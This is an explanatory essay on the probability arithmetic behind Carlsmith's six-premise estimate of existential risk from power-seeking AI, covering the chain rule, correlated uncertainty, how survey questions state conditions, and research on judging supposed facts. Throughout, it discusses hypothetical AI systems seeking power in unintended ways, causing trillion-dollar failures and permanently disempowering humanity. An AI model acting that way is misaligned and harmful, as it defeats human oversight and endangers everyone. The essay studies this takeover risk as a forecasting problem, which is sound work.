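# Conditional premises and correlated uncertainty in multiplied estimates of AI risk

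## What a premise-by-premise risk estimate multiplies

A premise-by-premise risk estimate gives the probability of a disaster by splitting the route to it into a series of claims. The forecaster assigns a probability to the first claim, then to each later claim on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities together. Reactor engineers use this method when they trace how a fault could lead to a damaged core. The main example for artificial intelligence is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith used six premises to estimate a probability of about 5% that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys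 humanity's long-term potential.

The probabilities in a premise-by-premise risk estimate are credences, meaning one person's degrees of belief, because there are no past cases to calculate them from. A conditional credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim on the assumption that certain other claims are true. Multiplying the conditional credences gives the total risk estimate.

### The six premises

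Carlsmith words his premises with two terms of his own. An "APS system" is an AI system with three properties. It has *advanced* capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It *plans*, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And it is *strategically aware*, which means that its model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. AlphaGo plans, but it is not an APS system because it models only the game of Go.

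The other term is "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. A system meets this standard if problems with its objectives never lead it to seek power in unintended ways on any input it will actually receive. Carlsmith contrasts this with full PS-alignment, which requires the same for every physically possible input. Whether a system meets the weaker, practical standard depends partly on where people use it and what they let it do.

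With those terms, the argument runs as follows. Each credence supposes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: by 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than ones that would not be but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
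| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Together, premises 3, 4 and 5 reduce the running product by a larger factor than the other premises do, from 52% to 5.4%. To reach a very different total, a reader would have to disagree with Carlsmith mainly about these three.

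Some of the wording is easy to misread. In premise 2, people can have "incentives" to build planning machines without wanting planning machines as such. If people want tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material, Carlsmith counts that as an incentive to build flammable tables. His 20% probability that the premise is false comes mostly from the chance that collections of specialised systems, which do not add up to an APS system, will do the valuable work. Premise 3 is a comparison, so it could fail either because practical alignment is not that hard or because misaligned systems look bad enough in testing that few people want to deploy them. Premise 4 describes a much smaller failure than premise 5. Its trillion-dollar threshold is, by Carlsmith's estimate, about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, and he thinks it far from certain that a failure of that size would go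 on to disempower everyone.

The total covers only this kind of disaster before this date. It excludes harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, and catastrophes from misaligned systems that do not seek power. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to over 10%.

### Why the product needs no independence

The licence to multiply comes from the definition of conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the usual one, a ratio:

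P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Treat "A and B" as a single claim, add a third claim C, and the same step gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is the chain rule. It works for any number of premises and does not assume that they are independent.

Two claims are independent when the truth of one does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B given A) = P(B). A forecaster can multiply their unconditional probabilities to find the probability that both are true only if the claims are independent.

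The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a parachute jump in its glossary of risk terms to explain event trees, the branching diagrams that reactor engineers use to show how an accident could unfold. The jumper dies only if both the main chute and the reserve fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main chute fails in 100 of every 10,000 jumps, and that the reserve fails in 10 of those 100. The chain rule gives 1% × 10% = 0.1%, which matches the count of 10 deaths in 10,000 jumps. The product is right even if one careless packer folded both chutes and made their failures correlated, because the 10% came from jumps on which the main chute had already failed.

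Now suppose that a tester opens the reserve on all 10,000 jumps and finds that it fails on 200 of them, or 2%. Anyone who multiplies 1% by 2% gets 0.02%, which is 2 deaths where there are really 10. The 2% is a true figure, but it answers the wrong question. (The error can run the other way. If the failure of one chute made the failure of the other less likely, the unconditional product would be too high.)

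Carlsmith intends his numbers to be conditional. On premise 4, he writes that once he supposes strong incentives and hard alignment, the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot", since people are then probably building systems that are both misaligned and tempting to use. The unconditional credence for premise 4 should be much lower than 65%, if only because APS systems can't do damage if nobody can build them, a possibility Carlsmith puts at 35%. A forecaster who multiplied unconditional credences would count that 35% against the total at premise 1 and again at each later premise.

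### Two things called correlation

People who discuss these estimates often say that the premises are "correlated", which can mean either of two things. Whether a criticism of multiplied estimates is right often depends on which one the critic means.

One kind of dependence is between the premises as events, where the truth of one changes the probability of another, as when the same careless person packs two parachutes. Correct conditional credences already account for this dependence, so it is no objection to multiplying them. A critic can still doubt that the forecaster's credences are correct, which may be a very good objection to the inputs.

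The other is correlated uncertainty about what the probabilities are. Suppose a jumper has two chutes of a new design. The chutes fail independently at the design's failure rate, but nobody knows whether that rate is 1% or 9%, and the two are equally likely. The best single figure for either chute is therefore 5%, and if one chute is worse than expected, so is the other. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. The actual chance is 0.41%, the average of 0.01% (if the rate is 1%) and 0.81% (if the rate is 9%).

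In reactor risk analysis, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation and says it arises when analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more events. An analyst who ignores it underestimates both the average risk and the uncertainty around that average. In its guidance, the NRC asks plant operators to include the effect in their calculations or justify treating it as negligible.

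Carlsmith's product need not be too low for the same reason. The 0.25% was too low because the second 5% was not conditional on anything. A main chute failure is evidence about the design. It raises the probability that the failure rate is the bad one from 50% to 90%, so the credence that the reserve will fail should rise from 5% to 8.2%. Multiplying 5% by 8.2% gives the correct answer, 0.41%. A forecaster gets the average right if they estimate each premise as though the earlier ones were true and update their view of any underlying factor that affects several premises.

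The forecaster cannot recover the spread from the total. A jumper told "0.41%" does not know whether this is a familiar design with a risk of 0.41% or the new one, whose risk is either 0.01% or 0.81%. This makes no difference for a single jump, but testing would be very useful for the new design and a waste of time for the familiar one. In an AI estimate, a shared factor plays the same role as the unknown failure rate here. A shared factor is one uncertain fact or general belief that affects several premises together, such as how hard alignment is.

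A small simulation shows how much uncertainty about the premises can affect the total. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a plain-language summary of Carlsmith's argument that Stephen McAleese re-edited for publication, ends with a program that draws a separate probability between 10% and 90% for each of the six premises, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. Most of the totals fall between 0 and 5%, the average is 1–2%, and the highest possible total is about 53%. If the program instead draws a single number for all six premises, each premise keeps the same range and average, and the highest and lowest possible totals stay the same. But the average total rises to about 8.5%, and more than a quarter of the totals are above 10%. Neither version is realistic. Uncertainty about the cost of computing in 2060 isn't perfectly correlated with uncertainty about whether losing power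 would be a catastrophe, but it seems just as odd to treat alignment difficulty and disempowerment as independent.

When Carlsmith used low-end and then high-end probabilities for all his premises, his overall estimate ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. Sampling from distributions over the premises narrowed that range somewhat, but he notes that this method "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations". The narrowing is to be expected, since separate draws are seldom all high or all low in the same run.

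### What Carlsmith claims for the numbers

He calls the estimate subjective and "highly-unstable", and reports that his central figure varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. He thinks the premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market. He also has doubts about the whole exercise, partly because the story seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future tend to be wrong. He discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about AI, and expects that this has biased his judgment in ways he cannot fully correct.

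Carlsmith gives numbers anyway because they make it easier to find out where people disagree than phrases like "significant risk" do. The summary's author assigns credences of 75%, 90%, 55%, 85%, 50% and 90% to the same six premises, for a total of about 14%, nearly three times Carlsmith's 5%. The totals alone would not show that premise 3 accounts for the largest part of the gap, with the author at 55% and Carlsmith at 40%, or that the author is more hopeful than Carlsmith on premise 6.

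Even so, the gap on premise 3 may partly reflect different questions. The summary defines PS-alignment there as good behaviour on all physically possible inputs. This is Carlsmith's *full* standard, and he too expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but he is unsure about practical PS-alignment. Carlsmith himself raises the risk that people will answer different questions when premises are this imprecise.

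He lists three ways in which the method itself could bias the result:

- It may be hard to imagine really updating on the truth of the earlier premises, so that people treat the premises as less correlated than they are.
- The total may depend too much on how many premises there are. Someone who is reluctant ever to go above 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve, even if both lists describe the same events.
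- The conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false.

The worry about updating concerns dependence between events and whether the credences people give are truly conditional. This worry and the one about the number of premises make up most of what the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is reaching a falsely low probability by listing many stages and multiplying middling probabilities. Correlated uncertainty is not on the list of worries and comes up only in Carlsmith's remark about sampling.

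He accepts the last item on the list. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power too. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on his credence in a power-seeking catastrophe before 2070, and he would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for these other routes. He does not think the gap is large, because he would feel a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false.

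As a partial check against the other two biases, he added an appendix with alternative versions of the argument, some of them shorter. He still split the question up despite the biases. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the forum post for his draft, he told a critic that leaving a claim whole is also risky, since it can obscure how many separate things must all be true.

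## Asking for each credence on the condition that the earlier premises hold

If a forecaster answers the wrong question at premise 4, multiplying correctly afterwards does not fix the mistake. Anyone who makes or collects such estimates therefore has to word each question so that its condition is hard to miss.

### Writing the condition down

Carlsmith ends every premise after the first with a vertical bar, the standard symbol for "given", followed by the numbers of the premises to assume true. Premise 2 ends with "| (1)", premise 3 with "| (1)–(2)", and so on up to premise 6 with "| (1)–(5)". Readers can easily miss this notation.

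His employer, Open Philanthropy, wrote the conditions into its questions when it asked outside reviewers for their own credences. The form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, is public in a copy filled in by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. Each premise has a name in capitals, and each later question repeats the names of all the earlier premises. For premise 6, the reviewer gives a probability "conditional on TIMELINES, INCENTIVES, ALIGNMENT DIFFICULTY, HIGH-IMPACT FAILURES, and DISEMPOWERMENT above".

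Before giving most of the numbers, each reviewer reads a summary of the relevant part of the argument and comments on whether it is persuasive. Carlsmith's own credences appear on the form only after the sixth answer, although the reviewers had already read his report. Reviewers then give an overall probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. The wording allows them to multiply their earlier answers or make a fresh judgment. Garfinkel replied that his answers implied 0.4%, so he multiplied.

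The form also explains what a credence is, using a choice between two lotteries. You think an event is less than 10% likely if you would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on 1 than win it when the event happens. This is usually extended to conditional credences by calling off the bet if the condition fails. For premise 4, a reviewer could imagine one prize that pays out if misaligned AI systems cause a trillion-dollar failure, and an equal prize that pays out if the die shows 6 or lower. Both are cancelled unless premises 1 to 3 all come true. Someone who prefers the first prize has a conditional credence above 60%. Because both prizes are cancelled together, doubts about the earlier premises, such as whether APS systems are possible, give the reviewer no reason to prefer either one.

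The date also needs care, because all six premises are headed "By 2070". Premise 1 holds if APS systems become feasible at any time before 2070, whether in 2035 or 2069. In an invented example, a forecaster who supposes that premises 1 to 3 hold thinks the systems are equally likely to arrive early or late, and puts the chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070 at 80% if they arrive early and 40% if late. The forecaster's credence for premise 4 should then be 60%, the average of the two. A forecaster who pictures only the early case will give too high a credence. Carlsmith notes that a later deadline would raise his numbers.

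### How much the condition changes the answer

Carlsmith gives premise 3, on alignment difficulty, 40% on the condition that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. In an appendix to the report, he gives it 35% in a shorter version of the argument that has no premise about incentives. Premise 3 requires that misaligned systems look attractive to deploy, and he explains in a footnote that he expects fewer of them to do so if nobody has a strong incentive to build APS systems.

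These two figures, together with his 80% for strong incentives, imply a third that he does not state. The 35% has to be an average over worlds with strong incentives and worlds without them. If x is his credence in alignment difficulty when incentives are weak, then

35% = (80% × 40%) + (20% × x),

which makes x 15%. His rounding leaves a lot of room here. If "35%" stands for anything from 32.5% to 37.5%, x could be anywhere between 2.5% and 27.5%. Even so, the gap between 40% and 15% is much larger than the gap between 40% and 35%, because strong incentives are likely on his view and dominate the average. Putting 35% into the six-premise product by mistake would lower the total only from 5.1% to 4.5%.

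The condition matters more for premise 4, where Carlsmith's conditional credence is 65%. He does not give an unconditional figure, but his other credences narrow it down:

- In 35% of cases APS systems are not feasible by 2070, so they cannot cause any failures.
- In 20.8% of cases premises 1 to 3 all hold. At 65%, these cases contribute 13.5 percentage points.
- In the remaining 44.2%, APS systems are feasible but incentives are weak or premise 3 is false. If the chance of a trillion-dollar failure in these cases were 10%, they would add another 4.4 points.

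The unconditional credence would then be about 18%, less than a third of the conditional one.

To find a conditional credence, a forecaster has to work out what else would probably be true if the condition held. Carlsmith does some of this in his comments on premise 4. If incentives are strong and alignment is hard, he expects less responsible developers to start using APS systems despite the risk, and others to follow to avoid falling behind. He gives a 35% probability to the premise being false, partly because of warning shots, which are smaller failures that would alert people to the problem. He expects a good number of these before any very large failure, so premise 4 can come true only if the world has not responded to them adequately.

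That has a consequence for premise 5. Anyone who supposes a trillion-dollar failure is probably also supposing that people saw several warnings and did too little. A forecaster who gives premise 5 a low credence on the grounds that society will react to early accidents has partly forgotten the condition. (A much bigger accident might still provoke a much bigger reaction, and Carlsmith allows for this. He thinks things look "dire" by that stage but still puts the chance that the failure does not go on to disempower humanity at 60%.)

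### Which premise to ask about first

The chain rule works in any order, so a forecaster with coherent credences will reach the same final probability however they arrange the premises. But some conditional questions are much harder to answer than others, and the order determines which ones the forecaster has to answer.

Premises 2 and 3 are a convenient test because Carlsmith gives enough numbers to multiply them in either order. All the credences here assume premise 1. In his order, he gives 80% to strong incentives and 40% to alignment being difficult given strong incentives, so the chance of both is 32%. In the reverse order, alignment difficulty comes first, at 35%. The forecaster then needs a credence for strong incentives given that alignment is difficult, and it must be about 91% for the product to be 32% again.

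| Order | First credence | Second credence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives, then alignment difficulty | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Alignment difficulty, then incentives | 35% | 91% | 32% |

The reverse question seems odd because the technical difficulty of alignment does not create a market for AI systems. But premise 3 also includes the claim that misaligned systems look attractive to deploy, which is some evidence that people have strong reasons to want them, so the credence rises from 80% to 91%. It is hard to see how anyone would arrive at 91% without doing the forward calculation first, because the forecaster has to reason from an effect back to its likely cause, which requires a view on how often the effect occurs without that cause. The forward order lets the forecaster reason from cause to effect, by supposing that companies badly want these systems and then asking how tempting a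 flawed one would be.

Reversing the order of all six premises would make things worse. The forecaster would first estimate the chance that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070 and that this is a catastrophe. Supposing that, the forecaster would have little doubt that such systems were feasible or that some of them sought power. The later credences would all be high, and nearly all the uncertainty would be in the first question, which is close to the one the forecaster wanted to break up.

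Estimating premises in causal order isn't always best. Suppose a fire service wants to know how likely a house is to have both faulty wiring and a fire this year. It counts fires and investigates their causes, but nobody inspects the wiring of every house. It would do better to estimate the chance of a fire first, and then the share of burnt houses that had faulty wiring. The reverse order works there because the service has records of fires and their causes, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes.

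### Conditions that go missing

The simplest mistake is to leave the condition out. Suppose a forecaster shares Carlsmith's views but gives an unconditional credence for each premise, and assume for simplicity that no premise can come true unless all the earlier ones do. The forecaster's answers would then be 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%, the running products of Carlsmith's conditional credences. The last answer, 5.1%, is already the probability that all six premises come true. Multiplying the answers together gives about 0.0026%, which is nearly 2,000 times too low. In practice the error would be smaller because a later premise can sometimes come true when an earlier one doesn't.

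This mistake is harder to spot in a survey. If the question doesn't state the condition, some respondents will assume it and others won't, and the median will mix answers to two different questions. This can happen with conditions that people don't usually think of as premises, such as whether to suppose that no nuclear war or pandemic halts AI development first. Carlsmith's premise 1 concerns what will be feasible by 2070, so the answer should include the chance of such an interruption. If respondents are told to set other disasters aside, they are estimating a different probability, and every question should state that condition.

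The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, nearly the same questions. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), the final section of the survey had one extra question. In it, forecasters were warned that they might fail to assume that all the earlier premises were true, and asked whether the product of their credences differed from the overall probability they would have given directly. This warning could prompt people to revise their answers, but a reminder beside each premise might have prevented the mistake.

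Conditions can also disappear when another writer restates the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses Carlsmith's six premises but says in a footnote, without giving a reason, that he treats them as unconditional claims. This matters little for his purposes, because he assigns no credences. He challenges the arguments for two of the premises, on alignment difficulty and power-seeking, by disputing how far intelligent agents would go to gain power. If the case for one premise fails, the whole argument is undermined, whether or not that premise is conditional.

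Thorstad's premises are hard to assign probabilities to as worded. His last premise is that "Such disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe." Someone who is sure that AI will never disempower humanity, but who thinks it would be terrible if it did, could reasonably answer 0% or 99%. With Carlsmith's conditional bar, the answer is 99%. The wording of Thorstad's premises omits the dependence between them, but his account still includes it, since he describes Carlsmith as arguing first for alignment difficulty and then, on that basis, for power-seeking.

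### Conditions that are too vague or too broad

A condition can be stated but still be too vague for a forecaster to estimate the next premise. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel said he found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately because he did not know what a trillion dollars of damage should look like. It might be a financial crash, a pandemic caused by a lab leak, a policy that slows economic growth, or the collapse of a very valuable company. An AI system that engineered a pandemic would be stronger evidence for premise 5 than one that caused a bad economic policy. He gave the two premises 50% and 30%, which together imply a 15% chance of disempowerment given premises 1 to 3, but said he would rather skip premise 4 and estimate that chance directly.

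Carlsmith agreed that the premise was somewhat ambiguous. Merging it with premise 5 would remove the ambiguity but would hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Another option is to keep the premise and have the forecaster list the main kinds of trillion-dollar failure, judge how likely each is given that one of them happens, and average over them as with the arrival dates.

Garfinkel made a related complaint about a step in Carlsmith's reasoning that is not one of the six premises. Carlsmith argues that if an APS system misbehaves at all because of faulty objectives, it will very probably seek power too. Garfinkel imagined a system whose trainers punish it heavily for violence and also punish it for using the only door marked "FIRE EXIT" in its training environment. In a new building, it stays non-violent but walks through other fire exits. The system is misaligned because it does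 something its designers did not want, but it does not seek power. "Given that the system is misaligned" covers both this system and one that plans to conquer the world, so a forecaster learns very little from it. Garfinkel preferred to ask directly how likely an APS system is to seek power in unintended ways, and Carlsmith replied that this might well be better.

Forecasters also have to read a premise the same way when they judge it and when they later suppose it. Garfinkel noted beside his 15% for premise 3 that he was unsure what counted as PS-misaligned and was assuming some minimum level of seriousness. His product is unaffected if he keeps this stricter reading for premises 4 to 6. If he had counted mild misalignment when judging premise 3 and then supposed severe misalignment for premise 4, the product would have been too high. Carlsmith points out that one person working alone can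 at least stick to a single interpretation.

### Stages that a catastrophe can skip

Even perfect conditional credences give only the probability that every listed premise is true. For the kind of catastrophe in question,

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with all premises true) + P(catastrophe with at least one premise false).

The product covers only the first term. The second cannot be negative, so Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on his own credence. The real risk could be lower than 5%, because a forecaster whose conditional credences are too high will overestimate the first term.

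Each stage that a catastrophe could skip adds something to the second term. Besides the scientist who builds an APS system out of curiosity and the lesser system that seeks power anyway, Carlsmith mentions that someone might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that never looked attractive to deploy, in which case premise 3 could be false. In his exchange with Garfinkel on the form for Open Philanthropy, he added that AI systems might run a very successful economy of their own and expand into space much faster than humans, so that they "outgrow" human institutions without causing any damage. Whether that satisfies premise 4 depends on how strictly one reads the premise, because Carlsmith offers the trillion dollars only as an example of high impact.

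His figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from the route without strong incentives. They imply a 65% × 20% = 13% chance that APS systems are feasible but incentives are weak, and a 15% credence in alignment difficulty in that case. If his credences for premises 4 to 6 stayed the same, this route would add about half a percentage point to the total. Those credences would probably be lower, since fewer people would be tempted to deploy the systems. This is consistent with the percentage point or two he adds for all such routes together, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled".

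One remedy is to cut the optional stage. The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix has no premise about incentives, so it already covers the case of the curious scientist. But the forecaster then loses whatever help the separate question gave. The forecaster can lose just as much by rewording the premise until it is necessary. "Some AI system is able to seek power" excludes hardly any catastrophes, but it is also true in nearly every future, so it does little to break up the problem.

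The other remedy is to keep the list and also ask how likely it is that all six premises were true, given that power-seeking AI has caused an existential catastrophe by 2070. Dividing the product of the six credences by the answer gives the full credence. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two implies an answer of roughly 70% to 85%. A forecaster who could easily imagine other routes and answered 50% would double the product from 5.1% to about 10%.

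## How well people judge probabilities on supposed facts

Clear wording does not help a forecaster who cannot work out what the condition implies. Carlsmith worries that people may not really update on the earlier premises, and this failure is also a central part of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky claims that people who only suppose that the early stages of a process succeeded change their view of the later stages less than people who watch it happen, even if they know that their credences should be conditional. Such forecasters will give late premises too little credence, at least where success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

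### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which split Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying 50% across six stages gives about 1.6%, and Silver's published figure was 2%. A month later he put the chance at about 5%, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*.

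By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages imply a 25% chance. A 75% chance would require about an 87% chance of passing each one.

Yudkowsky objects to the last two stages of Silver's forecast. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten most of the field. Yudkowsky does not insist that 2% was a bad forecast in August, since the nomination surprised many people.

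Correcting only those two stages raises the forecast to just 4.7% (four stages at 50%, then a 75% chance of finishing). The MetaFilter thread *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's later view that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". On that view, some of the probabilities for the first four stages were also too low, and the first was not conditional on any earlier stage.

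Silver's later figures are better evidence for Yudkowsky. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's list of his estimates, which were 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December and 12–13% in early January. Iowa did not vote until February, so in early January Trump had passed two stages at most. Four remaining stages at 50% each would give about 6%, and Silver's estimate was twice that. Watching Trump survive the autumn seems to have raised Silver's estimates for the later stages, although his original estimates for those stages were already supposed to assume that Trump had survived that long.

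Another explanation is that people had learned how Trump passed each stage, as well as that he passed. In August, a forecaster supposing that he would get through four stages had to average over every way he might do so, including scraping through against one strong rival. By late March, people knew his margins and who had dropped out. The conditional credence should equal the average of the credences people would hold after each possible history, but the credence after one particular history can be well above that average without anybody having made a mistake. We can't tell from one nomination which explanation is right.

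Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* quotes a different explanation from Silver himself, that the early forecasts "weren't based on a statistical model, which may have been most of the problem". He also thought there were too few past nominations to justify so low a number. Some analysts failed to update even on evidence they had already seen. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, commitment to the theory that the party establishment picks the nominee made it hard for analysts to accept polls that pointed strongly to Trump. If so, part of what Yudkowsky attributes to supposing may be ordinary stubbornness, which also affects how people judge observed facts.

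### Whether to give up multiplying

Yudkowsky concluded that people should stop using this style of reasoning, which is a much stronger claim than the one about supposing. The chain rule is a theorem, so a bad total must come from bad credences or from stages that a catastrophe could skip, rather than from the multiplication. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" tends to obscure this, because it sounds as though the mistake were the number of stages.

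Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. He answered that his probabilities were conditional. For instance, he had estimated the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to imagine what the world would be like at the later stages. If technology had advanced enough to scan a frozen brain, computers would probably be very cheap, so he thought it unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive.

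Kaufman conceded that it is "really hard" to reach the state of mind of someone who has seen A, B and C happen, and he counted this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He still preferred the method to an unaided guess, because going through the steps makes people think about what could go wrong. His evidence was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply these shares together. He says that these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate.

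That is good evidence for the arithmetic but rather weak evidence about how well people judge probabilities on a supposed fact. A shop can find out how many people pay after filling a basket by counting the people with full baskets who go on to pay. The condition has already been met in every case it counts, as it had been for the reserve parachutes that opened only after the main one had failed. AI systems have not yet caused a trillion dollars of damage, so anyone estimating what would happen after that has to suppose that they have.

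### Learning a fact and supposing it

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, directly compared supposing a fact with learning it in three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. In each experiment, they paired students in a "learn" group with students in a "suppose" group, so that both members of a pair faced the same questions.

The first two experiments used decks of 20 cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other, and each deck had a known mixture. The experimenter showed the student every card for about half a second, too fast to count. The student then shuffled the deck and drew one card face down. In the learn group, the experimenter uncovered one half, showing, say, a green square, and asked how likely it was that the other half showed a dog. In the suppose group, the card stayed face down, and the experimenter asked how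 likely a dog was, supposing that the square was green. Each experiment had 20 pairs of students, with five decks per student.

The third experiment, which was closer to forecasting, was about Bill Clinton's results in swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Students in the learn group watched the experimenter look up one state's result on an election website, then estimated the chance that Clinton had won a second state if he had won the first (or lost it, if he had lost the first). Students in the suppose group answered the same question without seeing any result. A control group of 20 estimated the chance for the second state alone.

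| Experiment and measure | Learned the condition | Supposed the condition | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cards: average error | 9 points | 16 points | not asked |
| 2. Cards, more lopsided decks: average error | 13 points | 21 points | not asked |
| 3. Election: average estimate | 64% | 53% | 51% |
| 3. Election: average squared error | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The students' election estimates are what Yudkowsky would expect. Supposing that Clinton had won one state hardly changed their estimates for another, and the difference between 53% and 51% could easily be chance. Learning the actual result in one state moved the estimates for the other to 64%. Clinton had won both or lost both in 60% of the pairs of states, so the learners' average was about right and the supposers' was too low. A student who answered 50% every time would have had the same squared error as the supposers, 0.25.

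The card experiments give less support than the abstract suggests for its conclusion that supposing has less impact than learning. In the first two of the three experiments, the groups' average estimates were almost identical, although the learner was closer to the truth in 16 of the 20 pairs each time. The direction of the supposers' errors depended on the decks. In the first experiment, the correct answers were on average about 13 points from 50% and the supposers' answers were 19 points away, so they were too extreme. In the second, the correct answers were about 30 points away, but the supposers' answers were only 18 points away and the learners' 23. Supposing made people less accurate in all three experiments, but it made their estimates too moderate in only two.

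Zhao and colleagues suggest that the supposers could not imagine what it would be like to believe the condition. It is unclear how far this applies to a careful forecaster. The participants were small groups of students giving quick answers with a single condition. Carlsmith spent months on his premises, and his 65% for high-impact failures is several times what his unconditional credence could plausibly be, so he is certainly not ignoring the condition as the students nearly did. But his sixth premise has five conditions, none of them as familiar as an election result.

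### Asking how strongly two claims are linked

Another approach is to ask people directly how strong the link is. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of getting people's judgments of how two quantities depend on each other. In two experiments, people were most accurate when they simply stated a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. They also found this method easier, their answers varied less, and they could not give mathematically inconsistent answers, as they could with some of the other methods. Experience with the quantities and training each helped somewhat.

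For yes-or-no claims, a stated correlation fixes the conditional credence. If A has probability p, B has probability q and their correlation is r, then

P(B given A) = q + r × √(q(1 − q)(1 − p)/p).

With both claims at 50%, a correlation of 0.2 gives 60% for B once A is true, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 75%. (Not every r is possible for every p and q, and an answer above 100% shows that the three numbers clash.)

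The formula can also be used to find the correlation implied by existing credences. Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives, 35% for alignment difficulty and 40% for alignment difficulty given strong incentives imply a correlation of about 0.2. A forecaster who had adopted these credences but thought that strong incentives and alignment difficulty were closely correlated would see that either the credences or that belief had to change.

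Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Methods*, found that averaging correlation estimates from several experts, or from several methods used by one expert, can improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. A forecaster could therefore give a conditional credence directly, derive a second one from a stated correlation, and average the two or look into why they differ. A forecaster who states a correlation still has to think about the supposed world, and neither study tested six linked claims about an event that can happen only once.

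### Why people also overrate long chains

The errors described so far mostly make totals too low. Older research found the opposite error, that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen.

In Maya Bar-Hillel's 1973 study of compound events, people chose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet was 0.9⁷, or about 48%. They seem to have started from the 90% chance of each draw and adjusted too little for the number of draws.

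Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy reported a related error among professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension. A suspension seemed far-fetched when no reason was given, and the invasion supplied a reason.

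Neither finding contradicts Yudkowsky, because the people in these studies judged a whole chain at once. Bar-Hillel's draws were independent, so one draw gave no information about the next. People went wrong in combining the steps, which multiplication does correctly. Her result therefore supports splitting a long story about AI into steps. Someone who finds each of Carlsmith's premises fairly plausible may feel that the whole argument is fairly plausible, and be surprised that the numbers multiply to 5%. Yudkowsky's criticism applies once the forecaster has split the story and has to estimate the later probabilities.

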